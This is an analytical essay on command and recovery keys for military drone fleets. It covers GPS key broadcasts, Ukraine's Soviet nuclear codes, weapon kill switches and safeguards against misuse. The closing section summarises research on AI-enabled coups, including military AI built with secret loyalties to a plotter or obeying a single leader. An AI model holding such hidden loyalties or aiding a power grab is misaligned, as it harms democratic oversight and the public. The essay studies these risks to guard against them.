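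The briefing doesn't identify the part of the navigation message that contains the keys. Steven Murdoch, a professor of security engineering at University College London, thinks he has found it. *The Empty Field that Wasn’t*, in Inside GNSS, presents his study of a 176-bit field that each satellite sends every 12.5 minutes. The official specification reserves the field for special text messages, but its contents look random. Each of the 45 permitted characters appeared about as often as chance would predict, and a compression program, which shortens text by exploiting repetition, could barely shorten the contents.

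Encrypted, compressed and truly random data can all pass such tests, so Murdoch also looked at when the messages changed. Within a few hours on 26 May 2011, all 31 active satellites switched to the same placeholder, an alternating pattern of ones and zeros that apparently means no message is loaded. Each satellite sent the placeholder for three to 24 hours, then began sending a new message. The US government had issued no public notice of a fleet-wide change.

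The study's archive covers 19 June 2007 to 23 January 2026, according to Murdoch's (2026) record of its code and data. The first version of the study reported 12.16 million observations of the field and 3,994 distinct messages. Murdoch later fixed a fault in his decoder, and Bentham's Gaze's *The Quiet Numbers Station* (2026) gives corrected totals of 24.09 million observations and 5,009 distinct messages. He says the main conclusions stand. On the corrected figures, satellites changed their messages about every 2.5 days before 2011 and about once a day for the next 11 years. The pace slowed abruptly in May 2022 and had fallen to one message every 4.2 days by early 2026. The operators may have moved key delivery to a newer signal or given keys a longer life, but outsiders don't know the reason.

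The Air Force briefing puts the start in March, but all the satellites switched together in late May, so its timeline doesn't quite match Murdoch's, though he called the two "a perfect match" in 404 Media's *The U.S. Military Quietly Turned GPS Into a Global ‘Numbers Station’*. His article treats a series of changes between January and June as a gradual start, which is reasonable but fits a wide range of dates. The briefing confirms that GPS satellites broadcast keys, so the main uncertainty is whether they do so in this field.

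Neither the briefing nor the study establishes how many receivers successfully loaded the keys. The briefing says many users rely on the broadcasts but some can't benefit from them. It also says a user's rekeying takes 12.5 minutes once a month, which seems at odds with a new message every day. This may be because the satellites take turns serving different groups. A sample schedule in the briefing assigns some days to American keys and others to those of individual allies or a coalition.

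### What the design implies after a takeover

Murdoch infers that the operators encrypt each new key under the current one. The briefing supports this, since it says that a receiver must be switched on and have a good daily key, or the user has to get the next key from the local key custodian.

As a result, whoever runs the satellites controls the route. According to Tyley, a planning system at the US military's space operations centre sets which satellites broadcast which keys. A usurper running that centre could stop sending keys to a particular ally or group of users. When their keys expired, their receivers would fall back on the civilian signal, which is easier to jam or spoof. The usurper couldn't exclude just one loyal battalion that shared a key with the rest of its group, but could stop sending new keys to the whole group and deliver them to supporters by hand.

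A receiver that misses a key also drops out of the system until somebody visits it. Receivers in storage, under repair or switched off to save batteries would drop out first. The longer a crisis lasted, the more receivers would need a visit.

A signed recovery message could avoid this second problem. Bentham's Gaze says that the key broadcasts use the civilian GPS signal, which every receiver can pick up without a key. A military receiver that has run out of keys can't decrypt the next one, but it could still receive an unencrypted signed message. If the operator used all 176 bits of the field, one satellite could deliver a 200-byte message in about two hours and an 8,000-byte message in just over three days. Sending different parts from several satellites at once would be faster. No public document describes a receiver that looks for such a message, so a force would have to build this capability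 into its receivers beforehand.

A recovery order would also need an operator willing to send it. American satellites already carry allied keys, and could carry an ally's recovery message in the same way. *Assessment of cryptographic approaches for a quantum-resistant Galileo OSNMA* (2023) describes how Europe's Galileo satellites broadcast the material that civilian receivers need to check that navigation data is genuine. A receiver that listened to both systems could get a recovery message from either operator, and a usurper in one country would be unlikely to control both.

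### Blocking and replay

A usurper who doesn't control the transmitter can still jam the receivers. Jamming is most practical around a few known bases and hardest against moving units. But jamming GPS near a base would also disrupt navigation for the usurper's own troops there, and jamming the fleet's radio channel would also block the usurper's orders. Custodians could therefore send the recovery order on frequencies that the usurper needs.

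Replaying a recovery message usually helps the lawful side, because a drone that missed the original can receive the copy, and one that has already installed the new root key ignores it. Anyone with a transmitter can help by rebroadcasting the message, even without knowing what it says.

An old recovery message can be dangerous if the custodians have had to replace the root key twice. Suppose their first message installs a new root key, a thief steals its private half, and they send a second message to replace it. If a drone in a depot has missed both, the thief can send it the first message. Because that message is genuine, the drone will install the stolen key. The thief could then lock out the custodians before the second message arrives. Custodians can reduce this risk by always sending the messages together, in order, or, if the drones have reliable clocks, by giving each message an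 expiry date.

### When only part of the fleet changes

Some drones will probably miss the message. Suppose the custodians broadcast it five times to the model fleet of 1,000 drones, 200 of which are in steel hangars that block the signal. If each of the other 800 has a 60 per cent chance of receiving any one broadcast, about 99 per cent of them, or 792, will receive the message and change their root key. That leaves about 208 drones with the old root. Another 50 broadcasts would make almost no difference to the ones in the hangars.

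The loyal commander can now control 792 drones and the usurper's general 208, but neither side knows which drones it controls. *Jamming Attacks and Anti-Jamming Strategies in Wireless Networks* (2021) describes GPS as one-way communication, so a drone can't use it to acknowledge a message. A drone with a radio could confirm the change, but the usurper might detect its transmission and send technicians there first. Custodians might prefer that the drones stay silent for the first few days, and test individual drones later with a harmless order.

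A mixed fleet is still better than an unchanged one, because each drone checks signatures on its own. A partial change causes more problems with shared keys. If the loyal headquarters changes the radio key to shut out the usurper, the 208 old-root drones will miss any later recovery message on that channel. Headquarters would have to keep repeating the message under the old radio key or without encryption. A partial change is more dangerous with the codes aircraft use to identify each other as friendly, because loyal units may fire on each other if only half of a force changes them.

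The custodians could instead tell every drone to store the message and switch at noon on the fifth day, so that more of the fleet changes together. But the usurper would have five days to respond, and on drones where the operational key can overwrite the recovery key, that would probably be enough time to defeat the recovery. Switching at once therefore seems better for root keys, while a fixed date makes more sense for the shared keys that follow.

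### Certificates lasting 1, 7 and 30 days

If the certificate authority stays loyal, it can refuse to renew the short-lived certificates of a usurper's officers, which removes them without delivering anything to the forces. The model fleet's certificates last 30 days, but its designers could have chosen seven days or one.

Suppose that on the morning of a takeover the authority renews the certificates of both the usurper's general and a loyal commander at a remote airfield. The usurper then cuts the network, and the drones keep accepting orders even without a fresh revocation list. The authority can reach the airfield only by courier, which takes three days. The last column of the table describes an ordinary three-day network failure in peacetime, when renewal dates are spread evenly and officers renew only on expiry.

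| Certificate lifetime | The general loses command | The airfield loses its commander, if no courier gets through | Life left in a new certificate when the courier arrives | Commanders locked out by the end of a three-day failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | After 1 day | After 1 day | None | All |
| 7 days | After 7 days | After 7 days | 4 days | 43% |
| 30 days | After 30 days | After 30 days | 27 days | 10% |

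One-day certificates cut off the general fastest, but they cut off the loyal airfield just as fast, and the courier can't deliver new ones before they expire. An enemy could also stop the entire fleet by jamming its network for a day. Thirty-day certificates let both the airfield and the general keep operating for a month. Seven-day certificates are a defensible compromise here because they last longer than the courier's journey. A force whose couriers needed ten days would have to accept certificates that last longer than that.

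Designers could also give remote units a sealed envelope of one-day certificates with future start dates. A unit could then work until the certificates ran out. But a disloyal unit could do the same, and the authority would again have to rely on revocation.

None of these certificate lifetimes helps if the usurper runs the issuing authority and renews only the general's certificate. Shorter lifetimes then hurt only the loyal side, which has to replace the root key before its own certificates expire. That might just be possible with one-day certificates and drones that take two hours to receive a message, but not with couriers.

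### Rekeying by hand

Drones that miss every broadcast must receive the recovery message by courier. Sending a signed message this way is less risky than sending secret keys, because the courier can lose or delay the message but can't alter it, and a usurper who captures it learns nothing useful. The custodians can therefore send dozens of copies with people they hardly know. New radio keys still require trusted couriers and fill devices.

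The technicians need physical access to the equipment, so its guards have to let them in. The crews may also decide for themselves whom to serve. Ukraine had claimed the six Su-24M bombers at one of its bases, but keeping them depended on the crews staying. *Interpreting the Bomb* (Sinovets and Budjeryn, 2017) recounts that on 13 February 1992, a few months after Ukraine became independent, the bombers left the base, supposedly on a training exercise, flew to Belarus and then to Russia, and never returned.

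Military GPS receivers keep their keys in a tamper-resistant module, and some equipment erases its keys when someone opens the case. These protections block lawful technicians as well as thieves, so a lawful owner needs a port for loading new keys without opening the case. If the port accepts any root key, anyone with brief physical access to the drones can take control of them. Requiring a valid recovery signature on the root key keeps out the usurper's technicians, but it also locks out the lawful side if the custodians who can sign are under arrest.

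In the model fleet, ten technicians who each visit 20 drones a day could treat all 208 in just over a day if the drones were in one place. If the drones were spread across 26 bases, eight at each, and the technicians travelled in pairs, with each pair visiting one base a day, they would need six days. If the usurper's troops held ten of those bases, the technicians would finish the other 16 in four days and leave 80 drones under the usurper's control.

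Real forces are far larger. The US military operates hundreds of thousands of GPS receivers, according to Inside GNSS. If 500 technicians each handled 20 receivers a day, they would need 20 days for 200,000, not counting travel. They would first need the keys. Space Dynamics Laboratory, a university-affiliated supplier that works within the National Security Agency's key system, says in its brochure *cost effective comsec keying services* that it sends most keys within 24 to 48 hours of a request and typically replaces lost keys within 24 hours in an emergency. The laboratory has reason to advertise its better results, and its service would be useless to a government that had lost control of the agency.

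### Ukraine, 1991–1994

Ukraine's inheritance of Soviet nuclear weapons is the best-known case in which one government held the weapons and another held the codes. Neither government was a usurper, since Ukraine had become independent and had agreed in December 1991 that a joint command would control the strategic weapons on its soil. But the case bears on how much protection codes give once someone else has the equipment, the bases and the engineers.

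*Ukraine Special Weapons*, a page by the Federation of American Scientists, counts 176 intercontinental missiles with about 1,240 warheads, several dozen bombers and some 600 air-launched missiles in Ukraine. Ukraine also had up to 3,000 short-range (tactical) weapons, which had gone to Russia by mid-1992. Oleksandr Skipalskiy, who headed Ukraine's military intelligence in the 1990s, told RFE/RL he had heard that Russia was determined to take these no matter what. He said the aim was to deprive Ukraine of the simplest nuclear devices, which needed no complex storage or maintenance. If he is right, the weapons Ukraine could most easily have taken over were gone within months.

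Formally, the leaders of the four states with Soviet nuclear weapons had to agree on any launch, but in practice the authority rested with the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, and the commander of the joint forces. An official American history quoted by the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, says that launch codes for preplanned strikes remained in the rocket army's underground command centres in Ukraine. Nobody denied that the authority to launch was in Moscow, and according to War on the Rocks, the keys to the centralised command system stayed there too.

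Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, wanted at least to be able to prevent a launch from Ukrainian territory. In April 1992 the head of Khartron, a Ukrainian firm that designed missile guidance, told him that engineers couldn't add a "blocking button" to the command system without Russia's agreement. By September Kravchuk had settled for an exchange of codes with the general who commanded the missiles in Ukraine. Sinovets and Budjeryn found no sign that the exchange included any technical means of stopping a launch. The arrangement depended on the general's willingness to call Kravchuk after receiving an order from Moscow.

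#### How long would it have taken to gain control?

Senior Russian officers told TIME magazine that Ukraine was doing everything it could to break the codes and would need six months to a year. They were most worried about 500 air-launched cruise missiles and the bombs. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s nukeless fate* gives a longer estimate of 12 to 18 months, but attributes it only to "Western analysts". Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command who had testified about the 1991 coup, thought in *Ukraine's Nuclear Backlash* (1993) that Ukraine might succeed within "several months" if it seized the missile forces intact. Sinovets and Budjeryn give a range of 6 to 18 months and cite two 1993 studies, by Martin DeWing and William Kincade.

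| Estimate | Made by | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Several months | Blair | Get round the locks on intact missiles and program new targets, with no interference from Russia |
| Six months to a year | Russian officers | Decipher the codes, especially for cruise missiles and bombs |
| 12 to 18 months | Unnamed Western analysts | Break the codes and gain complete operational control of the arsenal |
| 6 to 18 months | DeWing and Kincade | Gain control over launches |

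Much of the disagreement comes from considering different tasks. Deciphering the code for a cruise missile is a smaller job than running a whole arsenal independently. Blair thought the locks on the missiles were a minor obstacle and expected retargeting to take most of the time. He considered the bombers and their weapons the least protected part of the Soviet strategic forces, and called the coded locks on the cruise missiles "just gimmicks designed to buy time". But he also reported a belief that Russia had removed guidance components from the cruise missiles, and breaking the codes would not have replaced those parts.

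Blair's shortest estimate also assumed that Russia would allow the work. Russian military officials had warned that interference with the command system would be a direct military threat to their country. Ukrainian engineers would have had to work for months at known sites despite that warning.

The people making the estimates had interests too. Russian officers who wanted Western governments to press Ukraine to disarm had reason to describe an urgent danger. Sinovets and Budjeryn say that reports of Ukrainian tampering in 1993 are hard to corroborate or distinguish from Russian attempts to cause alarm. Euromaidan Press argues that disarmament was a mistake, so it had reason to present control of the weapons as achievable.

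Nobody tested these figures. Kravchuk and Yuriy Kostenko, a minister who wanted to keep some of the missiles longer, both said later that Ukraine had never seriously considered taking independent control. General Anatoliy Lopata, chief of the Ukrainian General Staff, said nobody had asked his staff to prepare for it.

Ukraine also had unusual advantages. A factory in Kharkiv had made devices that blocked unauthorised access to Soviet missiles, and the Pivdenmash plant had built the 46 newer missiles. If a usurper seized imported drones, the state would probably have nobody who knew their locks as well. But a drone is much simpler than a nuclear missile, and technicians with spare circuit boards wouldn't need to break any code.

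Even with the codes, Ukraine would have lacked much of what it needed. The newer missiles had a minimum range of 2,700 kilometres, too long to hit the European part of Russia. The 130 older ones used toxic fuel and were due to reach the end of their service life in 1998. Ukraine's space agency estimated that a Ukrainian guidance system, uranium enrichment and warhead production would cost $3 billion. Euromaidan Press puts the cost of making the existing arsenal independent at nearly $2 billion.

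A lawful government that kept its codes out of a usurper's hands could also withhold spare parts, software and maintenance, as Russia could with Ukraine's warheads. The usurper would then have to overcome the lack of both codes and support, giving the government time to negotiate or to reach its forces by another route. Negotiations with Ukraine produced an agreement in January 1994, and Ukraine announced in June 1996 that the last warheads had left the country.

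## Could the recovery mechanism itself be used to seize or disable the forces?

The most serious objection to an independent recovery key is that anyone who can sign a recovery order can take command of the drones, whether the order arrives by satellite, shortwave or memory stick. The recovery key adds a second key that can transfer command of every drone, and the office that runs the root key must have no power over it. Plotters who couldn't capture the certificate authority could target the recovery custodians instead. A foreign enemy could steal the key and save it for the start of a war. A president whom parliament had lawfully removed could accuse parliament of usurping power and ask the custodians to act.

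No public document describes a military recovery key of this kind in service, so there is no record of misuse to study. Suppose that the model fleet has one, fixed in hardware, and that any four of seven custodians can use it to install a new root key in the drones.

### A false declaration of usurpation

A president who has been removed from office could use the recovery mechanism to seize the forces. For example, parliament votes to remove the president, the chief of defence accepts the vote, and the certificate authority revokes the certificates of officers who refuse to accept it. The president then tells the custodians that the army has staged a coup. Much of what they can see fits this story, since an elected head of state has lost command overnight and officers loyal to the president are on the revocation list. If the president appointed three of the seven custodians, one more signature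 would be enough to make the drones install the president's root key.

How often the recovery mechanism was misused would depend mostly on how well custodians recognised false claims. Suppose, with invented numbers, that over two centuries a country has one genuine capture of its key infrastructure and five false claims of one. The custodians act on a genuine capture 90 per cent of the time and on a false claim 10 per cent of the time. On average, they would carry out 0.9 proper recoveries and 0.5 wrongful ones, so 36 per cent of all uses would be misuses. If they never missed a genuine capture, that share would fall only to 33 per cent. If they still acted on 90 per cent of genuine captures but on only 2 per cent of false claims, it would fall to 10 per cent.

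Real custodians might do worse than 10 per cent. After months of hearings, two South Korean courts drew opposite conclusions from the same deletion of phone data, and custodians might have only a few hours to decide.

### A stolen key in wartime

If an enemy steals the operational root key, the recovery custodians can lock the enemy out by installing a new one. But if the enemy steals the recovery key, there is no higher key that anyone can use to replace it, and even a loyal operational office can't disable it.

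The thief also has a good reason to wait. The custodians hardly ever use the key, so no failed orders would reveal the theft. When the war starts, the enemy could broadcast a recovery message to the fleet and reach the same 792 drones that five lawful broadcasts would. It could disable them, without having to fly them, by installing a root key whose private half nobody had kept. The drones would then reject every order. Ten technicians who together replace 40 circuit boards a day would need 20 working days to repair them all.

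Having several fixed recovery keys would help only if the owner acted before the thief, because a thief with one of four keys could use it to disable the other three. Splitting each key among custodians makes theft harder, but the Bybit thieves succeeded by deceiving the people who held the shares, without stealing any.

### The threat to use it

Custodians might be able to exploit their position without signing anything. A group with four of the seven shares could ask for money, a pardon or a change of policy without saying what it would do if the government refused. An ally with enough shares would have the same leverage.

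A dispute in October 2026 shows how hard such pressure can be to trace, although it involved a communications service rather than a root key. Ukraine flies drones using Starshield, SpaceX's military satellite service. Overnight on 13–14 October, terminals on fast-moving drones began to lose their connection. The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026) quotes the communications specialist Serhii Beskrestnov as saying that nobody had warned Ukraine's forces and that the speed limit disrupted a number of missions. By 15 October the terminals worked at up to 160 kilometres an hour, which is too slow for jet-powered drones.

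Reports conflict on who ordered the limit. *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites two US officials and a Western official who traced the order to the White House. h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026) adds that a senior US official denied that President Trump had made any such request, and that the White House described the disruption as a "technical malfunction". According to EconoTimes' *Musk Ordered Starlink Movement Limit Affecting Ukraine Drones, WSJ Reports* (2026), The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk gave the order, while the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said the Pentagon had issued no directive.

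Washington was reportedly pressing Ukraine at the time to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. Whether or not anyone meant the limit as pressure, American allies saw it as a warning about their own dependence, Nerozzi (2026) reported in *Allies fear relying on US after Starshield disruption showed 'kill switch' threat*.

A supplier can get similar leverage without a kill switch. TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* found no evidence that the F-35 fighter has one, but explains that a fleet would soon become unusable without American parts, maintenance and mission data. The United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019, mainly for buying Russian air defence missiles. A country that already relies this heavily on a supplier would give up less by letting that supplier hold a key share than a country that builds its own aircraft would. But a signed message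 could ground a fleet in minutes, while withholding parts takes weeks or months.

### Kill switches for exported weapons

The closest public debate about remote control over weapons began in 2014, after ISIS captured the Iraqi city of Mosul and three army divisions' worth of American-supplied equipment. In Scientific American's *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry*, Harvard professor Jonathan Zittrain proposed that such weapons have remote kill switches. He suggested that the switch could be held by the army that receives the weapons, the government that supplies them, or the UN Security Council, which would have to vote before using it.

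Zittrain himself raised the main objection, that a switch might fail when its owner needed it or, worse, that an enemy might trigger it. He proposed that weapons expire on a set date unless they received a signed renewal, which satellites would send routinely. He told Popular Science, in *Should Tanks Be More Like iPhones?*, that a hacker could then at most keep a weapon working past its expiry date and couldn't disable it.

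His bluntest critics were readers commenting on Schneier's *Kill Switches for Weapons* (2014), a blog post that linked to the essay. Most are anonymous, so their points have to be judged on their merits. One argued that an enemy with a cheap jammer could defeat any control that relied on GPS, whether or not the weapon kept working without a signal. The same reader asked what would power a clock in a missile that sits in a bunker for 20 years with its electronics off. Others expected that an enemy would eventually fake the disabling command, and that soldiers would then remove the switch from their own weapons.

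*MANPADS Proliferation Reduction by Design* (Small Arms Survey, 2015), a more careful study of shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, supports several of these worries. An American Stinger's battery runs for 45 seconds, and operators train to activate, aim and fire within ten seconds. A GPS receiver with no stored data can take 15 minutes to find its position, but it can read the time from the satellites in less than a millisecond, so a missile could check an expiry date instead of a location. The study describes controls as technically possible, but expensive to support and useless if the codes leak. It also predicts that importing governments will worry about a weapon that works only at certain times or places.

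In 2007 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates arms export controls, agreed to add launch controls to new missiles as the technology became available, provided that the controls did not make the weapons less effective for lawful users. That condition gives any army that dislikes launch controls a reason to wait. By early 2015 the Small Arms Survey knew of no such missile with secure controls.

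Zittrain largely agreed with his critics about physical access. He told Popular Science that someone who has the weapon can eventually defeat the lock, but that the time and effort required may still make the lock worthwhile. He also insisted on openness, saying in Johnson and Alluri's *Should weapons have a kill switch?* (2015), "This is not about a secret kill switch." He conceded that suppliers who trusted the switch might export more weapons, which would make matters worse if thieves then learned to get round it.

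His proposed kill switch is easier to defend than a recovery key because nobody disputed that ISIS had stolen the tanks. When two governments claim the same army, whoever holds the recovery key has to decide which government is legitimate.

### The case against built-in access

Computer scientists have a more general argument against second keys. In 2015 officials in the United States and Britain wanted technology companies to guarantee investigators access to encrypted data. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), written by fifteen specialists, argued that guaranteed access would reverse the practice of deleting keys straight after use, that it would make systems more complex, and that the stored keys would attract thieves. ESJ's *Experts Say Government Surveillance Backdoors Actually Make Things Worse* (2015) quotes the specialists' warning that complexity would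 probably introduce security flaws that were hard to detect.

In a talk that August, Abelson and colleagues cited the Clipper Chip as a precedent. The US government proposed this encryption device, which had built-in government access, in 1993 and later abandoned it. Matthew Blaze, one of the fifteen, had shown in 1994 that users could defeat the access feature and still use the encryption.

A defender of recovery keys can reply that investigators from many agencies in many countries would have used their access constantly, whereas custodians might use a recovery key once in a generation for a single purpose. Also, whoever holds the operational root key can already take over the drones, so the recovery key does not open a system that was previously closed.

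The first reply only weakens the argument about stored keys, because a key that can transfer an air fleet is worth years of effort to a foreign intelligence service. The objection about complexity may be stronger for weapons than for phones. To survive a usurper, the recovery key needs its own permanent program, its own input and protection from the rest of the firmware. Engineers would rarely use these parts outside tests, and a fault in the permanent program could stay in the fleet for decades.

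### Were the Minuteman codes all zeros?

Armed services may also quietly disable a lock that they expect to fail them. The best-known allegation concerns Minuteman, an American intercontinental missile. President Kennedy's government wanted technical safeguards against an unauthorised launch. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer and later a critic of nuclear policy, alleged in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) that the Air Force installed the locks but set the code to eight zeros. Robert McNamara, defence secretary for most of the 1960s, had believed that the locks worked as intended.

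After the press revived the story, a congressional committee asked whether it was true. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reproduces the military's answer that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile.

Blair (2015) replied with the Air Force's own documents. The launch manual in force in 1973 states that the code switches are normally set to 00000000. Its launch checklist has the crew turn the enable switch but includes no step for entering a different code. A manual from March 1978 includes that step, because the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had installed new panels in 1977. The command's official history for that year says the purpose was to remove the enabling code from the launch centres, so that a crew needed a code from higher authority.

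The denial might be narrowly defensible if the Air Force did not count the zeros as a code. Blair was a campaigner with a reputation at stake, and he chose which passages to quote. But the official history supports his most important point, that the launch centres had the enabling code themselves until 1977. The lock therefore could not stop a crew that decided to launch without orders.

Blair thought the Air Force worried more about delays to a lawful launch than about an unlawful one. The Air Force had some reason to worry about delays. In a review of a book by Eric Schlosser, Blair (2014) described secret studies which found that a few Soviet weapons could kill the American leadership and destroy its means of sending launch orders. Missiles that needed a code from the president could not then have been launched. According to Blair, the 1977 change was made to save money, not because of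 a new concern about rogue crews. The command wanted fewer crews, so it had to let one of the two officers on duty sleep, and the external code made up for this.

An air force that feared a false recovery order could secretly disable the recovery key on its drones, perhaps by leaving its input disconnected. The custodians might discover this only during a coup. To prevent it, inspectors from outside the service would have to choose drones at random every year and send each one a harmless test message. The service would probably object, with some justification, that every test gives a spy another chance to study the mechanism.

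### A key that can only suspend

One way to limit the damage is to give the custodians a key that can stop the drones but not command them. A drone that received a valid suspension message would land and reject all flight orders until it received a separate restoration message. A false declaration could then ground the fleet but not give the president control of it.

No published military design seems to work this way. Zittrain's expiry date comes closest, but jamming its renewal signal disables the weapons, whereas jamming a suspension signal keeps them working for a usurper.

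In a fast coup, suspension may come too late, or help the usurper by grounding drones that loyal units could have used. In a foreign attack, a stolen suspend-only key is nearly as harmful as a full one, because grounding the drones for a night gives the enemy most of what it wants. The designers could exempt air defences, or allow the custodians to suspend only a third of the fleet at once, but a usurper would then keep control of whatever the custodians could not suspend.

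### A public waiting period

A delay gives people time to expose a false claim. If a recovery order takes effect three days after its publication, Parliament, the courts and the press could dispute it before any drone changes its root key. In a genuine recovery, the order must still take effect before the operational office's own delayed changes do. If those changes take 30 days and the custodians need ten days to agree, their order takes effect on day 13, which leaves a reasonable margin.

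The usurper would still command the fleet for those three days and would know what was coming. In that time, ten technicians could replace the boards in 120 drones, and soldiers could arrest custodians or jam signals at the bases. A waiting period long enough to protect against every false declaration, say three months for a full court hearing, would give the usurper three months to take the same steps.

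During a war, the delay helps only if somebody can cancel a false order. If the operational office had that power, a usurper who held the office could cancel a genuine order. A better rule would let any four custodians permanently cancel a pending order. A thief with a copy of the recovery key could not then take over the fleet while loyal custodians were watching, unless jamming kept their cancellation from reaching the drones. The thief could still cancel a genuine recovery, but for a country at war whose command is loyal, that would be a much smaller loss than losing control of the fleet.

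### Public logs

After the DigiNotar break-in, engineers at Google designed Certificate Transparency to expose misissued website certificates. Certificate authorities record new certificates in public logs. Each log's operator signs a digest that covers every entry, so if someone later deleted an entry, the log would no longer match the signed digest. Major browsers reject a certificate without signed receipts from such logs. A drone could likewise reject any recovery order that lacks a receipt, which would stop anyone from using the recovery key in secret.

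The Starshield dispute shows why a public log is useful. *Senate Democrats demand Elon Musk preserve SpaceX records* (YAC News, 2026) reports that Senators Jeanne Shaheen and Chris Coons gave Musk until 30 November to confirm that SpaceX had kept its records of the cuts. A month after the cuts, the senators were still trying to learn who had given the order. Such a log would have shown which account issued the limit and when, but not who had contacted the account's owner beforehand. It also would not record a threat that succeeded without anyone using the key.

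If drones require a log receipt before they accept an order, the log's operators can also block a genuine recovery by refusing to issue one. Accepting a receipt from any one of several operators in different countries makes this less likely, but it also lets a thief choose the least watchful operator. If an enemy grounds the fleet an hour before an invasion, the log entry gives the defenders only an explanation and perhaps a few minutes' warning.

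### Different thresholds for stopping and restarting

Making suspension easier than restoration could let a minority of custodians disable the forces, even though grounding drones sounds safer than flying them. For example, with seven custodians, suspending the fleet might take three and restoring it five. A faction with three shares could then ground the fleet, and the other four custodians could not restart it.

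Let s be the number of shares needed to suspend, r the number needed to restore and n the total. If a faction holds exactly s shares, everyone else holds n − s, and they can undo its suspension only if n − s is at least r, that is, if s + r ≤ n. A scheme with seven shares that requires three to suspend and five to restore fails this condition, because three plus five is eight.

The table uses the same assumption as before, that a hostile faction has a 20 per cent chance of capturing each of seven custodians, independently of the others.

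| Shares to suspend / restore | Faction can ground the fleet and keep it grounded | Faction can undo a lawful suspension | Lawful custodians cannot suspend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 / 5 | 14.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 3 / 4 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 0.5% |
| 4 / 4 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 5 / 3 | 0.5% | 14.8% | 14.8% |

For a country that mainly fears a coup, requiring three shares to suspend the drones and four to restore them looks like the best of these options. A faction with three shares could still ground the fleet until four other custodians assembled, and could do it again the next day unless the drones limited how often each custodian could join a suspension. If the custodians needed 12 hours to assemble during an air attack, the country would have no drones for the first 12 hours of fighting. A country that mainly fears its neighbour might prefer to require five shares to suspend and three to restore,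 and accept that suspension would often fail against a usurper.

### Is the key worth having?

A recovery key reduces expected harm only if

p × a > m × d

where p is the chance that a usurper captures the key infrastructure during the fleet's service life, a is the harm that the key would then avert, m is the chance that somebody misuses the key, and d is the harm the misuse would do.

As an invented example, suppose a usurper's control of the fleet does 100 units of harm and the recovery succeeds 30 per cent of the time, so a is 30. If p is 2 per cent, the left side is 0.6. If m is 0.5 per cent and misuse also does 100 units of harm, the right side is 0.5, and the key is barely worth having. If m is 1 per cent, the right side rises to 1, and the key is not worth having.

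Safeguards change both the expected benefit and the expected harm of the key. A waiting period that halved the chance of misuse, but cut the success rate of recovery from 30 to 20 per cent, would give a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.25. The benefit would fall, but it would exceed the harm by 0.15 instead of 0.1. A suspend-only key that reduced a to 10 and d to 40 would give a benefit and a harm of 0.2 each.

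None of the four terms has a reliable estimate. Political scientists count coups, but a coup doesn't necessarily capture the key infrastructure, and there is no well-documented case of one taking over a military certificate authority. Even if 50 countries had run such systems for 20 years without a capture, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent per country per year at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, or about 6 per cent over a 20-year service life. In the first example the key is worth having if p is above 1.7 per cent, so such a record would not settle whether to have one.

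The chance of misuse is even harder to estimate, because no such keys are in service. It probably also rises with p, since a constitutional crisis makes both a real capture and a false accusation more likely. The harm averted depends on what would have happened without the key, and in Moscow and Ankara commanders stopped the plotters without replacing any keys. The harm from misuse depends heavily on timing, since grounding the fleet might lose the war on the first night of an invasion but might only cancel a few flights on a quiet afternoon.

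Exercises could measure how quickly the custodians assemble, how many drones receive a message and how many respond correctly, but not whom the custodians would believe. A state with frequent coups and no hostile neighbour probably has a higher p and a lower d than a stable state facing invasion, so it has a better case for a recovery key. But it may also have more trouble finding seven custodians whom a plotter couldn't reach.

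## What changes when AI systems take the place of soldiers and key custodians?

Commanders who refused to obey helped stop the plotters in Moscow and Ankara, but a force made up largely of machines would contain fewer people who could refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could therefore let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy.

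### A coup that needs little cooperation

Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to take part. Suppose a plot needs 50 officers to carry out its orders, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing and raising the alarm. The chance that none of them does is 0.95^50, or about 8 per cent. If machines that always obey replace 45 of the officers, that chance rises to 0.95^5, or about 77 per cent.

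Human officers watch each other before deciding whether to support a coup. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said that soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side, a view he takes from the coup researcher Naunihal Singh. Plotters therefore try to look as if they have already won, and a minority can succeed while the majority is unsure what everyone else will do. If AI systems replaced the soldiers, Davidson suggested, it would be enough for 10 per cent of them to be secretly loyal to the plotter if the other 90 per cent did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

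Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar name three developments that would raise the risk:

- Leaders could openly make an AI workforce loyal to themselves alone. A head of state might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military AI obey presidential orders. Davidson thinks current US law might allow robot soldiers of this kind.
- Developers could build in secret loyalties, so that machines appeared to serve the state but followed somebody else when it mattered.
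- A few people could have exclusive use of the most capable AI for planning, hacking or designing weapons.

They describe four ways to stage a coup with military AI. The implications for command keys in the last column are inferences.

| Route | What the plotter does | Would command keys stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | Gives orders to machines built to obey one leader | No, the orders carry valid signatures |
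| Secret loyalty | Activates machines that already favour the plotter | No, the machines don't need a valid order |
| Hacking | Breaks into many machines at once | Not if the flaw lets the hacker bypass the signature check |
| Secret build-up | Builds new machines in factories with few workers | No, the builder chooses their root key |

Every route but the last requires armed forces to have already deployed many autonomous machines. Armies are cautious about deploying them, and in April 2025 the three researchers said their argument depended on AI far more capable than any that existed. The researchers expect competition between states, or a war, to overcome this caution, and they point out that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions.

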